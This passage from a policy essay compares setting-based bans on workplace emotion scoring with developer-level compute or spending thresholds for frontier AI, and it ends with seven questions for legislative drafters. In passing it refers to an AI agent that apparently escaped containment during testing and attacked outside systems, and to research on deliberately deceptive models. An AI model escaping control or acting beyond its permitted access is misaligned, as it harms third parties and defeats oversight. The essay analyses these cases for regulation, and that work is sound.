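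Kwon and Casper add that a model used in-house may change continuously. The EU's rules require its developer to reassess it after a material change, but the developer decides which changes are material. Outsiders may never learn that an internal model has acquired new tools, whereas customers would notice a new version of a product.

### The argument for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes that duties instead apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research. The duties could then cover how the company trains, secures and uses all its models. Bank regulators similarly examine a bank's overall controls as well as its individual loans.

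A threshold based on company spending fits the July intrusion best. A company above the line would have to run its tests safely whether or not it planned to release the models. Lawyers would not need to argue about when a model entered service. The company also couldn't escape its duties by replacing one large model with several smaller ones.

The experts who advised Newsom found thresholds based only on the developer generally undesirable. A small company can build a dangerous model, while a large one may build only low-risk tools such as a spelling assistant. Kwon and Casper identify another limit in New York's original law, under which the state would learn from registration who the large developers were but not which systems they ran internally.

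California's SB 53 addresses part of this criticism by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test. It also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models. These developers must send the state quarterly summaries, according to Kwon and Casper. Both SB 53 and New York's law leave important terms undefined, such as what counts as using a model "extensively" within a company. By contrast, the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would allow enforcement only when a company released a system externally.

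### How the designs compare

A setting-based ban fits harms that come from power over someone, while a threshold fits harms that come from what a model can do, so a legislature concerned about both kinds of harm needs both rules. An anger score harms a call handler because the employer controls the handler's pay. Hugging Face had no such relationship with OpenAI's models, which could have attacked anyone whose computers they could reach.

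Neither design is clearly harder to evade. An employer can't stop being an employer, but it can analyze text instead of voices or rename the score. Horiuchi finds the same weakness in California and Colorado laws that protect data measured from the nervous system. A developer can, for example, train just below a compute threshold or keep a model in-house. A large training run would be harder for a developer to hide than a mood feature would be for an employer.

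Breaches of the emotion ban are hard to find but fairly easy to prove once an authority has a settings log and some saved scores. Under a threshold, the regulator can easily find the developers, because there are so few, but proving that one's risk assessment was inadequate may take months of expert work, particularly if the developer chose the tests.

The setting-based ban ages better than a threshold because employers will still have power over their staff when today's models are obsolete. However, a ban limited to biometric data will miss more uses as text analysis improves. A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated within a few years. A spending or revenue test should last longer, but more ordinary companies will exceed it as the industry grows.

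How much a rule burdens harmless uses depends heavily on the duties it imposes. The emotion ban forbids some tools that would help people, such as software that privately warns an employee of burnout. A threshold forbids almost nothing and places its costs on a few rich companies, so it is tolerable if it covers some harmless models. If crossing the threshold triggered licensing or a ban on development, covering harmless models would be much harder to defend, because an error could keep a useful model from everyone.

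A setting-based ban is the better choice for workplace emotion scoring, even though it is hard to police. For an agent that may cause harm before release, a rule on the developer is better than one on the model alone. Compute can still help identify which developers to cover.

### Questions for a drafter

Horiuchi's scheme uses ordered questions to decide which duties apply to a system. A drafter can choose between designs in a similar way, and should answer all seven questions below because one technology may need several rules.

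1. **Does the harm depend on who receives the result?** If so, start with a setting-based ban that names the relationship, such as employer and worker.
2. **Who else has the same power over people?** Add those settings, or give a reason for leaving them out that would survive comparison with the ones included.
3. **Does the source of the data change the harm?** If not, leave it out of the ban. If brain implants or constant recording add a further harm, write an extra duty for them.
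4. **Is the output harmful whoever receives it, and can a tester recognise it?** If both are true, use an output ban. For general-purpose systems, make liability depend on the provider's safeguards.
5. **Could serious harm occur before release, or be impossible to undo?** If so, use a threshold, and make the developer's duties begin during training.
6. **Could a small model cause the same harm?** If so, use compute only as a first filter. Let the regulator designate smaller models, and make sure that criminal law covers the people who misuse them.
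7. **Who could discover a breach?** Give that person or body access to the necessary records, and require developers to report serious incidents even when they happen during tests.

For the frontier chatbot that judges staff mood, the answer to the first question is yes. In response to the third, the drafter would stop limiting the ban to biometric data and forbid employers to use AI to assess their workers' emotions from any data. The law itself should state the exceptions for private training and medical help. For the seventh question, works councils could have a right to see the settings log.

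Whether to ban police lie detectors depends mainly on the second question, because a suspect is even less free to refuse than an employee. If the drafter still allows them in order to catch criminals, the law should at least require evidence that they work.

For the escaped agent, the fifth question leads to a threshold, and the drafter has to decide how to treat research. Exempting everything before release would exempt the period when the agent escaped. Pistillo's comparison with chemicals suggests a narrower exemption for small experiments under controlled conditions. Researchers could still train a small deceptive model to study it, but a company testing its most powerful agents would have to contain them and report an escape. These requirements would burden some legitimate safety research that needs large models. A regulator could reduce that burden by approving secure facilities in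 advance, so that researchers didn't need permission for each experiment.

Banning by setting or by compute threshold would work poorly for the small open model that someone retrains to attack networks. The harm doesn't depend on a workplace or school, and the code the model writes may look the same as code that a security team uses to test its own systems. A threshold low enough to include the model would also include thousands of harmless ones. Unless the original developer could have foreseen and prevented the retraining at reasonable cost, drafters should leave this case to criminal law, and the regulator should spend its budget on helping companies repair their networks.
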